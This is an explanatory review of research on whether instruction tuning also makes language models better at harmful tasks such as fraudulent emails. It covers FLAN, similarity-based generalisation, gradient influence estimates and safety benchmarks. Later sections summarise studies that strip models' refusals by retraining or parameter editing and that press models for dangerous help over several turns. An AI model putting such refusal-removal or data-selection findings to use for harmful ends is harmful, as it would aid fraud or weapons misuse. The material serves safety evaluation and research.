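# Does better instruction tuning also make language models better at harmful tasks?

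## Instruction tuning and the concern about harmful tasks

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers give the model many tasks written as instructions, each with its answer, and adjust it until it produces such answers. Afterwards the model can often do tasks that were not in the tuning data, from the instruction alone and without worked examples, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. This is why one chatbot can both summarise a contract and translate a letter, and it may also be why the same chatbot could write a fraudulent email. The model receives all of these requests as short instructions, and nothing in the tuning procedure separates the useful ones from the harmful ones. Several papers that introduce tuning methods warn that their gains could spread to harmful tasks.

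Instruction tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Such a model tends to treat an instruction as the opening of a document and continue writing. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked Google's LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to translate "The dog runs." into French. It continued with "The dog runs after the cat". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, shows a recent 3-billion-parameter base model also continuing an instruction instead of following it.

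Instruction tuning changes this with training examples of the following form:

- Instruction: Please translate this sentence to French.
- Input: The dog runs.
- Answer: Le chien court.

The model receives the instruction and the input, and training adjusts its parameters to make the answer more probable. The model learns almost nothing about French from one such example, but from thousands of examples across dozens of tasks, it learns to produce an answer when given text in this format.

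Refusal training, which is separate from instruction tuning, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It can use the same format of instructions and answers, such as a request for a fraudulent email paired with a polite refusal. Developers also train models on human preferences. In the usual procedure, as *From Tokens To Agents* describes it, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. An instruction-tuned model that has also had refusal training is an aligned model.

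The word "instruct" in a model's name does not show which kind it is. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a widely available instruction-tuned model, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. It is hard to say why the model refused so few, because the developers of such models do not publish their alignment data.

### How FLAN tested unseen tasks

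The standard way to show zero-shot generalisation dates from 2021, when Wei and colleagues tuned the model LaMDA-PT on instructions and named the result FLAN. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten instruction templates by hand. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset for judging film reviews also produced instructions to write a review.

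It was hard to decide what should count as unseen. In some earlier work, a dataset counted as unseen if it was left out of training, so a model tuned on one collection of film reviews and tested on another would count as having generalised. FLAN used a stricter rule, under which a dataset was unseen only if no dataset from any of its clusters had appeared in tuning. Testing several clusters therefore meant tuning several models, each with a different cluster left out. The researchers also removed closely related tasks. When they tested inference, they left paraphrase detection out of tuning too, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also follow from each other.

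Wei and colleagues then compared FLAN with models that had no instruction tuning. FLAN scored higher than GPT-3, OpenAI's larger model of 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use the template that did best on a separate development set, which slightly favors FLAN. The comparison with LaMDA-PT shows the effect of instruction tuning more clearly, because the two models differ only in that tuning. The table gives some of the reported scores, with FLAN's averaged over its templates.

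| Unseen task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, a few examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA, % correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2, % correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDB, % correct) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

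In the first three rows, the base model did about as well as FLAN once its prompt contained between one and ten worked examples (middle column). The model already had the knowledge of French and trivia before tuning, and tuning made it respond to a plain request. On IMDB, FLAN's gain was much larger than the base model's gain from a worked example, though the base model was given only one. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt that applies to instruction tuning in general, that its improvements can be superficial and leave reasoning unchanged. If tuning mostly makes a base model's existing abilities easier to use, then the people it helps most with misuse are those who could not have gotten the base model to do the same tasks.

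Two further experiments help explain the gain. In one, the researchers tuned on the same tasks but deleted the instructions, leaving only inputs and answers. The average score over four unseen clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Replacing the instructions with the names of the task and dataset raised it only to about 47. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough, and the wording of the instructions accounted for much of the gain. In the other experiment, the researchers added clusters to the tuning data one at a time. Performance on the unseen clusters kept rising and had not levelled off at seven, although the sentiment cluster added almost nothing.

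The gains did not extend to every task. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks involving common sense and pronoun resolution. Many of the seven amount to finishing a sentence, and Wei and colleagues explain the result by saying that an instruction is redundant when the task is already text prediction. FLAN also failed at some trivial requests, such as returning the second word of a sentence.

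Model size also mattered at the time. Tuning helped the versions with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but it made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the tuning tasks used up a small model's capacity. Later models have not always followed this pattern. In *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model improved on unseen tasks after only 160 training examples. Even smaller models can gain from a newer kind of training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, with a larger model scoring its answers against a checklist for each prompt. The small model's average on three tests of instruction following rose from 18.8 to 37.6. Such gains may or may not be useful to someone with bad intentions, but they no longer require a very large model.

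### Harmful tasks, ability and willingness

A harmful task is one whose successful completion would help someone do harm, such as writing a fraudulent email. Because the definition depends on how the output can be used, a harmful task can require exactly the same skills as a harmless one. For example, Kim and colleagues print a training prompt that asks for a friendly workplace email welcoming an employee back and explaining a company policy on doctor's notes. A model that learns to get the tone and details of that email right has learned most of the skills needed to write a convincing message from a fake employer.

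The formal definition of zero-shot generalisation also places no restriction on what a task is for. In rough terms, He and colleagues divide all tasks into a seen set and an unseen set. Each task $T$ has an instruction $I_T$ and a number of inputs $x$ with correct outputs $y$. After training on the seen tasks, a model $M$ generalises to an unseen task $T$ if its output $M(I_T, x)$, compared with $y$, scores above a chosen threshold. The unseen set can therefore include "write a fraudulent email" as well as "translate this sentence".

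Whether a model is dangerous at a harmful task depends on its ability and its willingness, which are easy to confuse. Ability is how well the model performs the task when it attempts it. Willingness is whether it attempts the task, and does not refer to attitudes or intentions. Researchers measure willingness by the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Papers often report this as the attack success rate.

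A model's ability to do a task and its willingness to do it can change separately. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. On FollowBench, a test that puts several requirements into one request, the rate at which its answers met every requirement rose from 35.3% to 40.9%. The requests were ordinary ones with nothing to refuse, so the rise reflects better performance, not a change in willingness. The same could happen with harmful requests. Two models might have identical compliance rates because both answer every request for a fraudulent email, but one might write clumsy emails that fool nobody while the other writes emails that sound like a real bank's.

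In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models first to decline questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, and then to decline harmful requests. The models learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general capability. Training in the reverse order also produced many safety refusals but substantially reduced general capability. Refusal training can therefore change a model's willingness without reducing its general capability, though it does not always do so.

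A single safety score may not show whether a model's willingness to do harmful tasks has changed or its ability to do them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo 3, an openly published family of models, at different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final instruction-following version 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the share fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. Some of the base model's safe answers may have been failures to follow the instruction rather than refusals, since a base model can wander off the subject, as LaMDA-PT did with the running dog. The final model gives far fewer unsafe answers, but these figures don't show whether it would do a harmful task better or worse than the base model if it complied.

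### What the authors warned of

The warnings are short and appear in the closing statements on ethics or broader impact that many AI papers include, partly because conferences ask for such statements.

Wei and colleagues, who developed FLAN, wrote that instruction-tuned models may need less data and expertise to use, and that such lower barriers "could increase both the benefits and associated risks of such models". This fits their results, since FLAN responded to a sentence of plain English, whereas a base model that needs carefully chosen examples is a tool for specialists. The tuning also took less than 2% as many training steps as the original model had needed. In that statement, they proposed no remedy for the added risk.

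He and colleagues write more directly about models' ability to do harmful tasks. Their paper studies how the order of training examples affects zero-shot generalisation and proposes an ordering that improves it. They note that the techniques "could potentially be utilized for enhancing generalization on harmful tasks as well". They suggest clear policies on responsible use and engaging stakeholders to gather diverse perspectives as possible mitigations. They do not say who would write the policies, who the stakeholders are, or how either measure would affect a model that someone else trains with the published method.

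The third warning dates from July 2026 and concerns willingness more than ability. In the method of Kim and colleagues, a "tutor" model compares two answers to the same prompt and, when they are equally good, adds a requirement to make the prompt harder. They warn that a method for making models follow instructions more closely could also make them follow harmful instructions more closely, should someone choose starting prompts or scoring checklists with a harmful aim. Their claim is narrower than He and colleagues' warning, which has no such condition and would also cover a model trained only on harmless tasks. The narrower claim is hard to dispute, since a model rewarded for carrying out harmful instructions will presumably get better at it. The wider claim is more interesting but could well be false.

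As precautions, Kim and colleagues used a public, non-adversarial collection of prompts, scored answers for general quality, and did not release the trained models. Withholding the models probably protects little, because the paper describes the whole method, including the tutor's prompts, and a full training run took about 19 hours on four H100 processors.

None of the three papers reports a test of whether better instruction tuning also makes models better at harmful tasks. FLAN's evaluation covers conventional language tasks such as inference, reading comprehension and translation. He et al. measured performance on similar unseen tasks and on ordinary dialogue. Kim et al. used three instruction-following benchmarks and one creative-writing benchmark. They left safety tasks to future work and said their method might help less there.

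*DIAL* (2026), a more recent paper, comes slightly closer to answering the question. It introduces a method for increasing or decreasing how strongly a model adheres to an instruction, and warns that stronger adherence can make harmful behaviour easier to elicit. Its one piece of direct evidence is a model that refused a malicious persona in an ordinary prompt but partly adopted it under the method, which is evidence about the model's willingness rather than its ability. The paper also states that the method had not been tested on the standard benchmarks of harmful requests.

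The missing experiment would tune a copy of a base model on harmless instructions, with no refusals among the answers, and then give both versions the same harmful tasks, much as FLAN's designers compared tuned and untuned models on held-out task clusters. It would have to grade the quality of the harmful answers as well as count them. It would also have to test the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, both because FLAN's own results make that comparison hard to leave out and because someone determined to misuse a base model would supply such examples.

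## How tuning on some tasks improves others

Research on harmless tasks gives some idea of which harmful tasks would gain from instruction tuning. Developers can improve a tuned model's performance on unseen tasks by using more tasks or more varied ones, starting from a larger model, writing out the reasoning in the answers, and carefully choosing and ordering the training examples. Experiments on the choice and order of examples suggest that performance on an unseen task improves most when the training data includes similar examples.

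### Task variety, model size and worked reasoning

Collections of tuning tasks grew quickly after FLAN. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) introduced one with more than 1,600 tasks and reported that tuned models generally did better on unseen tasks than untuned ones. An exception was T0, an earlier tuned model that barely improved on the model it came from. The researchers suspected that T0's training prompts differed too much in style from the test prompts. In a review of this research, He and colleagues report that more tasks, enough examples of each task and larger models all improved generalisation.

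The variety of tasks seems to matter more than the number of examples. *The CoT Collection* (2023) presents 1.84 million training examples across 1,060 tasks. When the researchers trained on smaller random samples, they found that keeping a wide range of tasks mattered more than adding examples. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues trained more than a thousand models from twelve base models of about 7 billion parameters each. For three of the base models, they compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000 and found no consistent advantage for the larger number.

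The kind of data made more difference. Tuning on Alpaca or UltraChat, two general-purpose collections, raised scores fairly consistently across Harada and colleagues' benchmarks, while tuning on samples from FLAN's datasets lowered most of them. Each sample covered only a handful of those datasets, so the results may not apply to FLAN as a whole.

The answers in *The CoT Collection* also contain worked reasoning, so a model learns from the steps of a solution as well as its result. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding such answers to the tuning data greatly improved performance on unseen tasks. One plausible reason is that a bare answer such as "42" is useful for only one problem, while the steps that lead to it may recur in many others.

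Model size probably matters partly because a larger base model can already do more. In 2025, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with their base models. Across tasks, a tuned model's scores without worked examples in the prompt correlated significantly with its base model's scores with examples.

### The choice and order of examples

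He and colleagues wanted to know when generalisation appears during tuning and which examples cause it. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from Meta, with 16 examples per training step, saved a copy of the model every ten steps, and tested each copy on unseen tasks. On a version of the *Super-NaturalInstructions* collection, scores for agreement with reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first ten steps, or 160 examples.

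So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model much about the tasks. The scores may have risen partly because the model learned to answer briefly and stop. One of the scores, exact match, gives no credit for a correct answer followed by extra text.

The researchers doubted the scores. Exact match gives no partial credit, and two others counted overlapping words, so they could miss a correct answer in different wording. The researchers also tried a second model as a judge, but it could not reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For the rest of the study they used the loss, which is lower when the model gives the reference answer a higher probability. On all three collections they tried, the loss on unseen tasks reached its lowest point within 50 steps.

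The next experiment used Flan-mini, a collection of 1,825 tasks, of which the researchers kept 225 for testing. They compared three orders of training examples:

- Random: all the examples in shuffled order.
- Round-robin: one example from each task in turn.
- Clustered: all the examples of one task, then all those of the next.

Random and round-robin training produced similar loss curves. With clustered training, the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly, including three where it dropped at steps 150, 400 and 450. This suggests that a small group of training examples caused much of the improvement. The evidence is fragile, though, because each unseen task had at most five test questions, and for one task the drop disappeared when the researchers sampled different questions.

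To find out which training examples helped, He and colleagues measured how similar each one was to the test examples. They ran each instruction and its answer through a small model that converts text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the researchers compared examples by the angle between their embeddings (cosine similarity). They then scored each training example by combining its average similarity to the test examples with its similarity to the nearest one.

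They then trained the model on the most similar examples first, on the least similar first, or in random order. Starting with the most similar examples reduced the loss on unseen tasks quickly and to a low level, while starting with the least similar did worse than random order. Sorting individual examples by similarity also worked better than sorting whole tasks by their average similarity. The researchers conclude that the human idea of a "task" is a poor guide to what a model will generalise to, because two examples of the same task may have little in common and examples of different tasks may be similar.

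Both parts of their similarity score have a weakness. The average is the same whether the test examples are all alike or widely spread, and the similarity to the nearest test example ignores all the others. He and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that gives every test example an equal say, called Test-centric Multi-turn Arrangement:

1. For each test example, find the most similar training example that is still in the pool.
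2. Put the training examples found in this way into a group and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat until the pool is empty, which produces a series of groups that are less and less similar to the test.
4. Train on the groups in that order.

The procedure does not need task labels, so the researchers could also test it on ShareGPT and NoRobots, two collections of ordinary chatbot dialogue. Nearest-first training lowered the loss fastest and by the most on both collections and on Flan-mini, and the reverse order did worst.

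Another experiment separated the effect of seeing similar examples from the effect of seeing them early. One model trained only on dissimilar examples, and another trained on dissimilar examples followed by similar ones. Their losses were about the same until about step 950, when the second model reached the similar examples and its loss fell further. Similar examples helped even late in training, though most at the start.

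He and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation in instruction tuning is a form of similarity-based generalisation between single examples, and that it is "not truly 'zero-shot'". They acknowledge that, because of the cost, they tuned only one model, with few runs. They also acknowledge that they measured loss instead of success at the tasks, and that their similarity measures may lack a strong theoretical foundation.

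Their warning about harmful tasks matters less for deliberate misuse, because their orderings require examples of the target task in advance. Someone who already had good examples of a harmful task could simply train on them, so the ordering would add little. It is more worrying that the same effect might occur by accident, when ordinary training data contains examples close to a harmful task.

### How one training step affects another task

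Some theory supports the idea that training on one example should help with similar ones. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives an estimate of how training on one example changes a model's loss on another.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $z$ for a training example and $z'$ for an example of some other task. The loss on $z$ is $\ell(z;\theta)$. Its gradient, $g(z)$, is a list with one number for each parameter, which shows how steeply the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, a training step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction:

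$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g(z)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number. The move also changes the loss on $z'$, since both examples share the same parameters. For a small move, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the approximate change:

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z';\theta) \approx \langle g(z'),\, \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. Replacing $\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta$ with $-\eta\, g(z)$ and reversing the sign gives the fall in loss:

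$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle$$

If training on the two examples would change the parameters in similar ways, the inner product is positive and a training step on $z$ also improves the model on $z'$. If the changes would be opposite, the inner product is negative and the step makes the model worse at $z'$. If the inner product is close to zero, the step has almost no effect on $z'$.

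In an example with invented numbers, a model with two parameters and a step size of 0.01 trains on a sales email whose gradient is (3, 1).

| Other example | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 1) | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent appeal for money | (2, 2) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 | 0.08 |
| Specialist chemistry problem | (0, 1) | 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 |

Training on the sales email helps with the fraudulent appeal eight times as much as with the chemistry problem. If real gradients follow this pattern, ordinary instruction tuning should help most with harmful tasks that resemble ordinary ones, and least with those that need rare knowledge. The invented numbers only illustrate this prediction, and testing it would require real harmful tasks.

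The formula works the same way when $z'$ is harmful, such as a fraudulent appeal, because it contains only two gradients and a step size. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the formula in *LESS* to choose training data, and counted it as an advantage that the method "does not require any specific relationship" between the training example and the target. The same calculation can rank harmless training examples by their similarity to harmful ones.

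The formula also does not separate ability from willingness. The reference answer to a request for a fraudulent appeal is the appeal itself, and a model that starts with a refusal gives that text a low probability. Its loss can fall because it has become better at writing appeals or because it has become less likely to refuse. A fall in loss on harmful answers is therefore weak evidence of greater ability, unless the model already answered such requests before tuning.

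### Where the estimate fails

The derivation drops a term that grows with the square of the step size, so the estimate is only good for small steps. Garima and colleagues checked it on a 240,000-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps was 0.978. That is excellent, but the network is tiny compared with a language model, and the test covers only single steps.

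Gradients change over the many steps of instruction tuning. One can add up the estimates over all the steps at which the model trains on $z$, but this requires the gradients at those steps, which depend on everything the model has trained on before. Someone choosing training data would therefore need to know how training will go before deciding what to train on. Xia and colleagues address this by first training briefly on a random 5% of the data, saving several copies of the model and combining the estimates from each. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) still relies on a short preliminary run of this kind.

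Using only a few saved copies may make the estimates less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of AI models. *ClusterUCB* (2025) describes earlier work in which the one-step estimate became less informative as training went on, so the researchers recalculated it after every training period.

Developers also usually tune language models with Adam rather than the plain gradient descent of the textbook case. Adam adjusts the size of each parameter's step according to past gradients, so the step is no longer $-\eta\, g(z)$. Xia and colleagues replace $g(z)$ with the update that Adam would make.

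They also correct for answer length. Short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones, so the plain formula favors short training examples, and this made their trained models markedly worse. They therefore compare only the directions of the two lists, not their sizes. In the invented example, the similarity to the sales email would then be 0.89 for the fraudulent appeal and 0.32 for the chemistry problem. The appeal still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from eightfold to less than threefold.

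Researchers have had less success with influence functions, which are related estimates of how a model would change if it were retrained without a given example. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly on all three tasks it tested, and attributes this partly to errors in the approximations they require. The one-step formula avoids some of those approximations, so the result is not direct evidence against it. But a calculation that works for one small step is better suited to predicting which tasks will gain more than others, and should not be trusted to predict how much a whole tuning run will improve a harmful task.

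### Tests of the similarity account

The formula works fairly well for choosing data. Xia and colleagues started with about 270,000 instruction examples and a few examples of a target task, then selected the 5% of the instruction examples whose gradients best matched those of the target examples. Training on that 5% often gave better results than training on the full set.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of whether similarity predicts improvement. They sorted a pool of instruction examples into ten groups by their distance from a target task, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group, and measured its loss on the target. They did this for five target tasks and three measures of distance.

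With distances based on gradients, closer groups gave lower losses, and the closest group gave the lowest loss on every target. With sentence embeddings, the kind of measure He and colleagues used, the relationship was weak, and for one target the lowest loss came from the farthest group. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different embedding models and He and colleagues mostly varied the order of the data. Still, He and colleagues seem to have been right that similarity matters, but their way of measuring it seems rather poor.

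In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on four models using only the gradient from the output layer, which takes less compute. Higher similarity was associated with lower loss in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task.

But lower loss did not always mean better performance. In Nayak and colleagues' experiment, the closest group by sentence embedding gave better task scores than the closest group by gradient on four of the five targets, despite a much higher loss. Randomly chosen examples also often did as well as carefully selected ones, especially with more data. The mismatch between loss and performance is a problem for He and colleagues' conclusions, which rest mainly on loss. It would also be a problem for a study of harmful tasks, because a fraudulent email can fool its reader even if it differs completely from the reference answer.

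Deciding which tasks count as similar is also difficult. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, separated the subject of a problem from the method of solving it. They built 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics, each solved either by finding a quantity that stays constant or by counting the same collection in two ways. They trained models on one combination of subject and method and tested them on another that shared either the method or the subject.

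Across five base models, training on problems with the same method gave scores 10.8 percentage points higher on average than training on problems with the same subject. The difference was 14.3 points on a second set of 800 problems with different subjects and methods. Training on the same method gave higher scores in all 40 comparisons, even though problems on the same subject were more similar by both word overlap and sentence embedding. Training on the same subject with a different method lowered the average score of one model, Qwen3-4B. The problems were machine-generated and purely mathematical, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to tasks such as writing emails. The result agrees with Xia and colleagues' observation that matching gradients selects examples with similar reasoning, while other selection methods often choose examples with the same topic or language.

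If the finding extends to harmful tasks, a task's subject is a poor guide to whether tuning would improve it. Tuning on news articles about fraud might improve a model's fraudulent appeals only slightly, while tuning on honest charity letters might improve them a lot, because those letters also have to establish trust, describe a need and ask for money. Removing every mention of fraud from the tuning data might therefore do little to prevent the improvement.

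In Harada and colleagues' experiments, perplexity predicted improvement better than similarity to the test did. Perplexity measures how poorly the base model predicts a text, and models generally gained more from data with lower perplexity. Similarity still mattered somewhat, since mathematical data helped with mathematics and programming data with programming. But programming data also improved a wider range of tasks than mathematical data did, and the same dataset could help one model a lot and another hardly at all. Tuning data might therefore make a model better at a harmful task even if the data does not obviously resemble that task.

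Two further studies give modest support to the similarity account. In *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was about 3% more accurate on a target task after tuning on one similar dataset than after tuning on a dissimilar one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned four versions of Llama 2 13B on sets of tasks at increasing distance from two inference tasks. Performance on those two tasks fell consistently with distance, but the trend was not statistically significant, which they attribute to having only two target tasks.

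### Tasks that need rare knowledge

The gains described above were mostly on tasks similar to the training data, and instruction tuning may not help with harmful tasks that need rare knowledge. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested their models on tasks outside all the clusters used in tuning, and the tuned models solved none of the tasks that the base models failed when given worked examples. They conclude that tuning extends what a model learned from its original training data but does not give it fundamentally new capabilities. If so, tuning a model on sales emails and film reviews should not teach it specialist chemistry that it lacks. Their experiments used plain instruction tuning on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, so the conclusion may not hold for the long reinforcement learning that developers now add.

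However, a task that needs rare knowledge could still show a large gain if the base model already had that knowledge. FLAN improved a lot on trivia questions, but its base model already had the knowledge, since Wei and colleagues found that the base model did just as well when shown a few examples. In the invented calculation, the sales email and the chemistry problem share only the second parameter. This parameter might represent whatever helps a model answer an instruction at all, which would benefit nearly every task early in tuning.

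The prediction about rare knowledge should therefore be tested against a base model that has been given worked examples. If the base model has no examples, tuning might appear to improve a specialist chemistry task as much as a fraudulent appeal, simply because the tuned model now attempts both. Tuning should add very little on the chemistry task once the base model has examples, and a large gain would count against the prediction. Someone without specialist knowledge may struggle to find or write such examples, so tuning could still help that person considerably even if it taught the model no chemistry.

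## Whether instruction tuning makes harmful output better

It is hard to test whether instruction tuning improves harmful output, because a model may refuse a request, such as one for a fraudulent email, and leave nothing to grade. Some researchers instead ask harmless questions about hazardous subjects, which models seldom refuse. Others grade only the harmful answers that a model does give, or first stop the model from refusing. Most of this work compares finished chatbots, so it is more useful for finding out which models are dangerous than for finding out which stage of training made them dangerous.

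### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger a model's refusals hold back. They studied models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Ideally they would have put realistic dangerous requests to each model and compared the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore measured two simpler quantities and multiplied them:

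$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy stands for the model's ability, and the compliance rate for its willingness.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that an attacker might need, but they are generally harmless in themselves. One asks whether mustard gas is a solid, a liquid or a gas at room temperature. The researchers counted as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability as the start of its response, which works even if the model would have refused.

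The compliance test used 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, written by a language model. An automatic grader judged whether each response complied. The "safety gap" is the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability with and without its refusals.

Two invented models illustrate why the researchers test both versions. Model A knows more than Model B but refuses much more often.

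| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with refusals | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B, with refusals | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A, refusals removed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B, refusals removed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Model A is much less dangerous than Model B as released, but it becomes the more dangerous of the two once someone removes the refusals from both, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

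Two of the real models, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, behaved in much the same way. On biology, the 1.5-billion-parameter version was 67% accurate and complied with 75% of dangerous requests, for a score of about 0.50. The 72-billion-parameter version was 84% accurate but complied with only 21%, for a score of about 0.18. When the researchers removed the refusals, the small model's score rose to about 0.60 and the large model's to about 0.82.

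The next table gives the biology results for five sizes of Meta's Llama 3 models. The researchers removed refusals in several ways, some by retraining and one by editing the parameters directly. These figures come from a short round of retraining that they applied to every size. The last two columns are products of the rounded figures.

| Parameters | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Capability before | Capability after |
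|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed at any size, so Meta's refusal training seems to have left the hazardous knowledge in place. The gap between the two versions grows with size, which Dombrowski and colleagues also found for Qwen2.5. They conclude that evaluators who test only the released version of an open-weights model will underestimate what a malicious user could do with it. Some developers now test refusal-free versions themselves, as OpenAI did with its open-weights model gpt-oss.

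Between the smallest and the largest Llama, accuracy rose by about half, and compliance after retraining also rose by more than a third. The increase with size therefore partly reflects how thoroughly the retraining worked on each model, not only greater knowledge.

The formula also gives credit for guessing. A model that guessed at random would get about 25% of four-option questions right, so it would score about 0.25 if it complied with every request. A standard correction subtracts 0.25 from the accuracy and divides the result by 0.75. This lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 and the largest one's from 0.85 to 0.80. The largest model's accuracy is then almost twice the smallest's, compared with about 1.5 times before the correction.

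A more serious limitation is that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can write a useful answer. The researchers tested this separately by having another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, grade responses to 100 harmless trivia questions. The short retraining lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's response-quality score from 93% to 70%, although its accuracy on hazardous biology was still 73%. Editing the parameters directly also removed its refusals, but left its response quality at 92%.

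If a model's answers can get worse without any change in its multiple-choice accuracy, they can presumably also get better. Instruction tuning might greatly improve a model's fraudulent emails without affecting its WMDP score. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that their measure will overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones that stand in for them.

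These results suggest that refusals hide a model's hazardous knowledge without removing it. They don't show whether the knowledge came from the original training or from instruction tuning, because every model in these experiments had already been tuned. Finding out would require the same measurements on the untuned base models.

### Separate scores for knowledge, defence and harm

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, object to rating a model's danger with a single number. In September 2026 they reported tests of twelve commercial models on biology and chemistry, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They scored each model on three things:

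- Knowledge: 3,773 multiple-choice questions, with a score that allows for how difficult each question is.
- Defence: how well the model holds out, from 0 to 100, when another model presses it for dangerous help over five rounds of conversation.
- Harm: how often the model gave no compliant answer to 200 open-ended requests, and how severe its compliant answers were, from 0 to 100.

The severity score depends on how complete and practical an answer is, how easily someone could get the resources it calls for, and how far the answer goes beyond public information.

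Each score can mislead by itself. A model with a lot of hazardous knowledge may refuse to share it, and a model that nearly always refuses may still give a very dangerous answer on the rare occasions when it complies. The scores also have different units, so Jin and colleagues consider it meaningless to add them up. They do, however, multiply the two parts of the harm score to get what they call expected harm:

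$$\text{expected harm} = (1 - \text{non-compliance rate}) \times \text{severity}$$

This product has the same form as the one Dombrowski and colleagues use, but severity is a grade of the harmful answers themselves rather than of answers to separate harmless questions, so it is a better measure of whether harmful output has improved.

Models with similar expected harm can still differ greatly in how often they comply and how severe their answers are. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every request at an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no compliant answer to 10.5% of requests, but its other answers had an average severity of 77.1, for an expected harm of 69.0. If someone got DeepSeek-V4-Pro to answer every request, its expected harm would rise to about 77, assuming the withheld answers were as severe as the rest.

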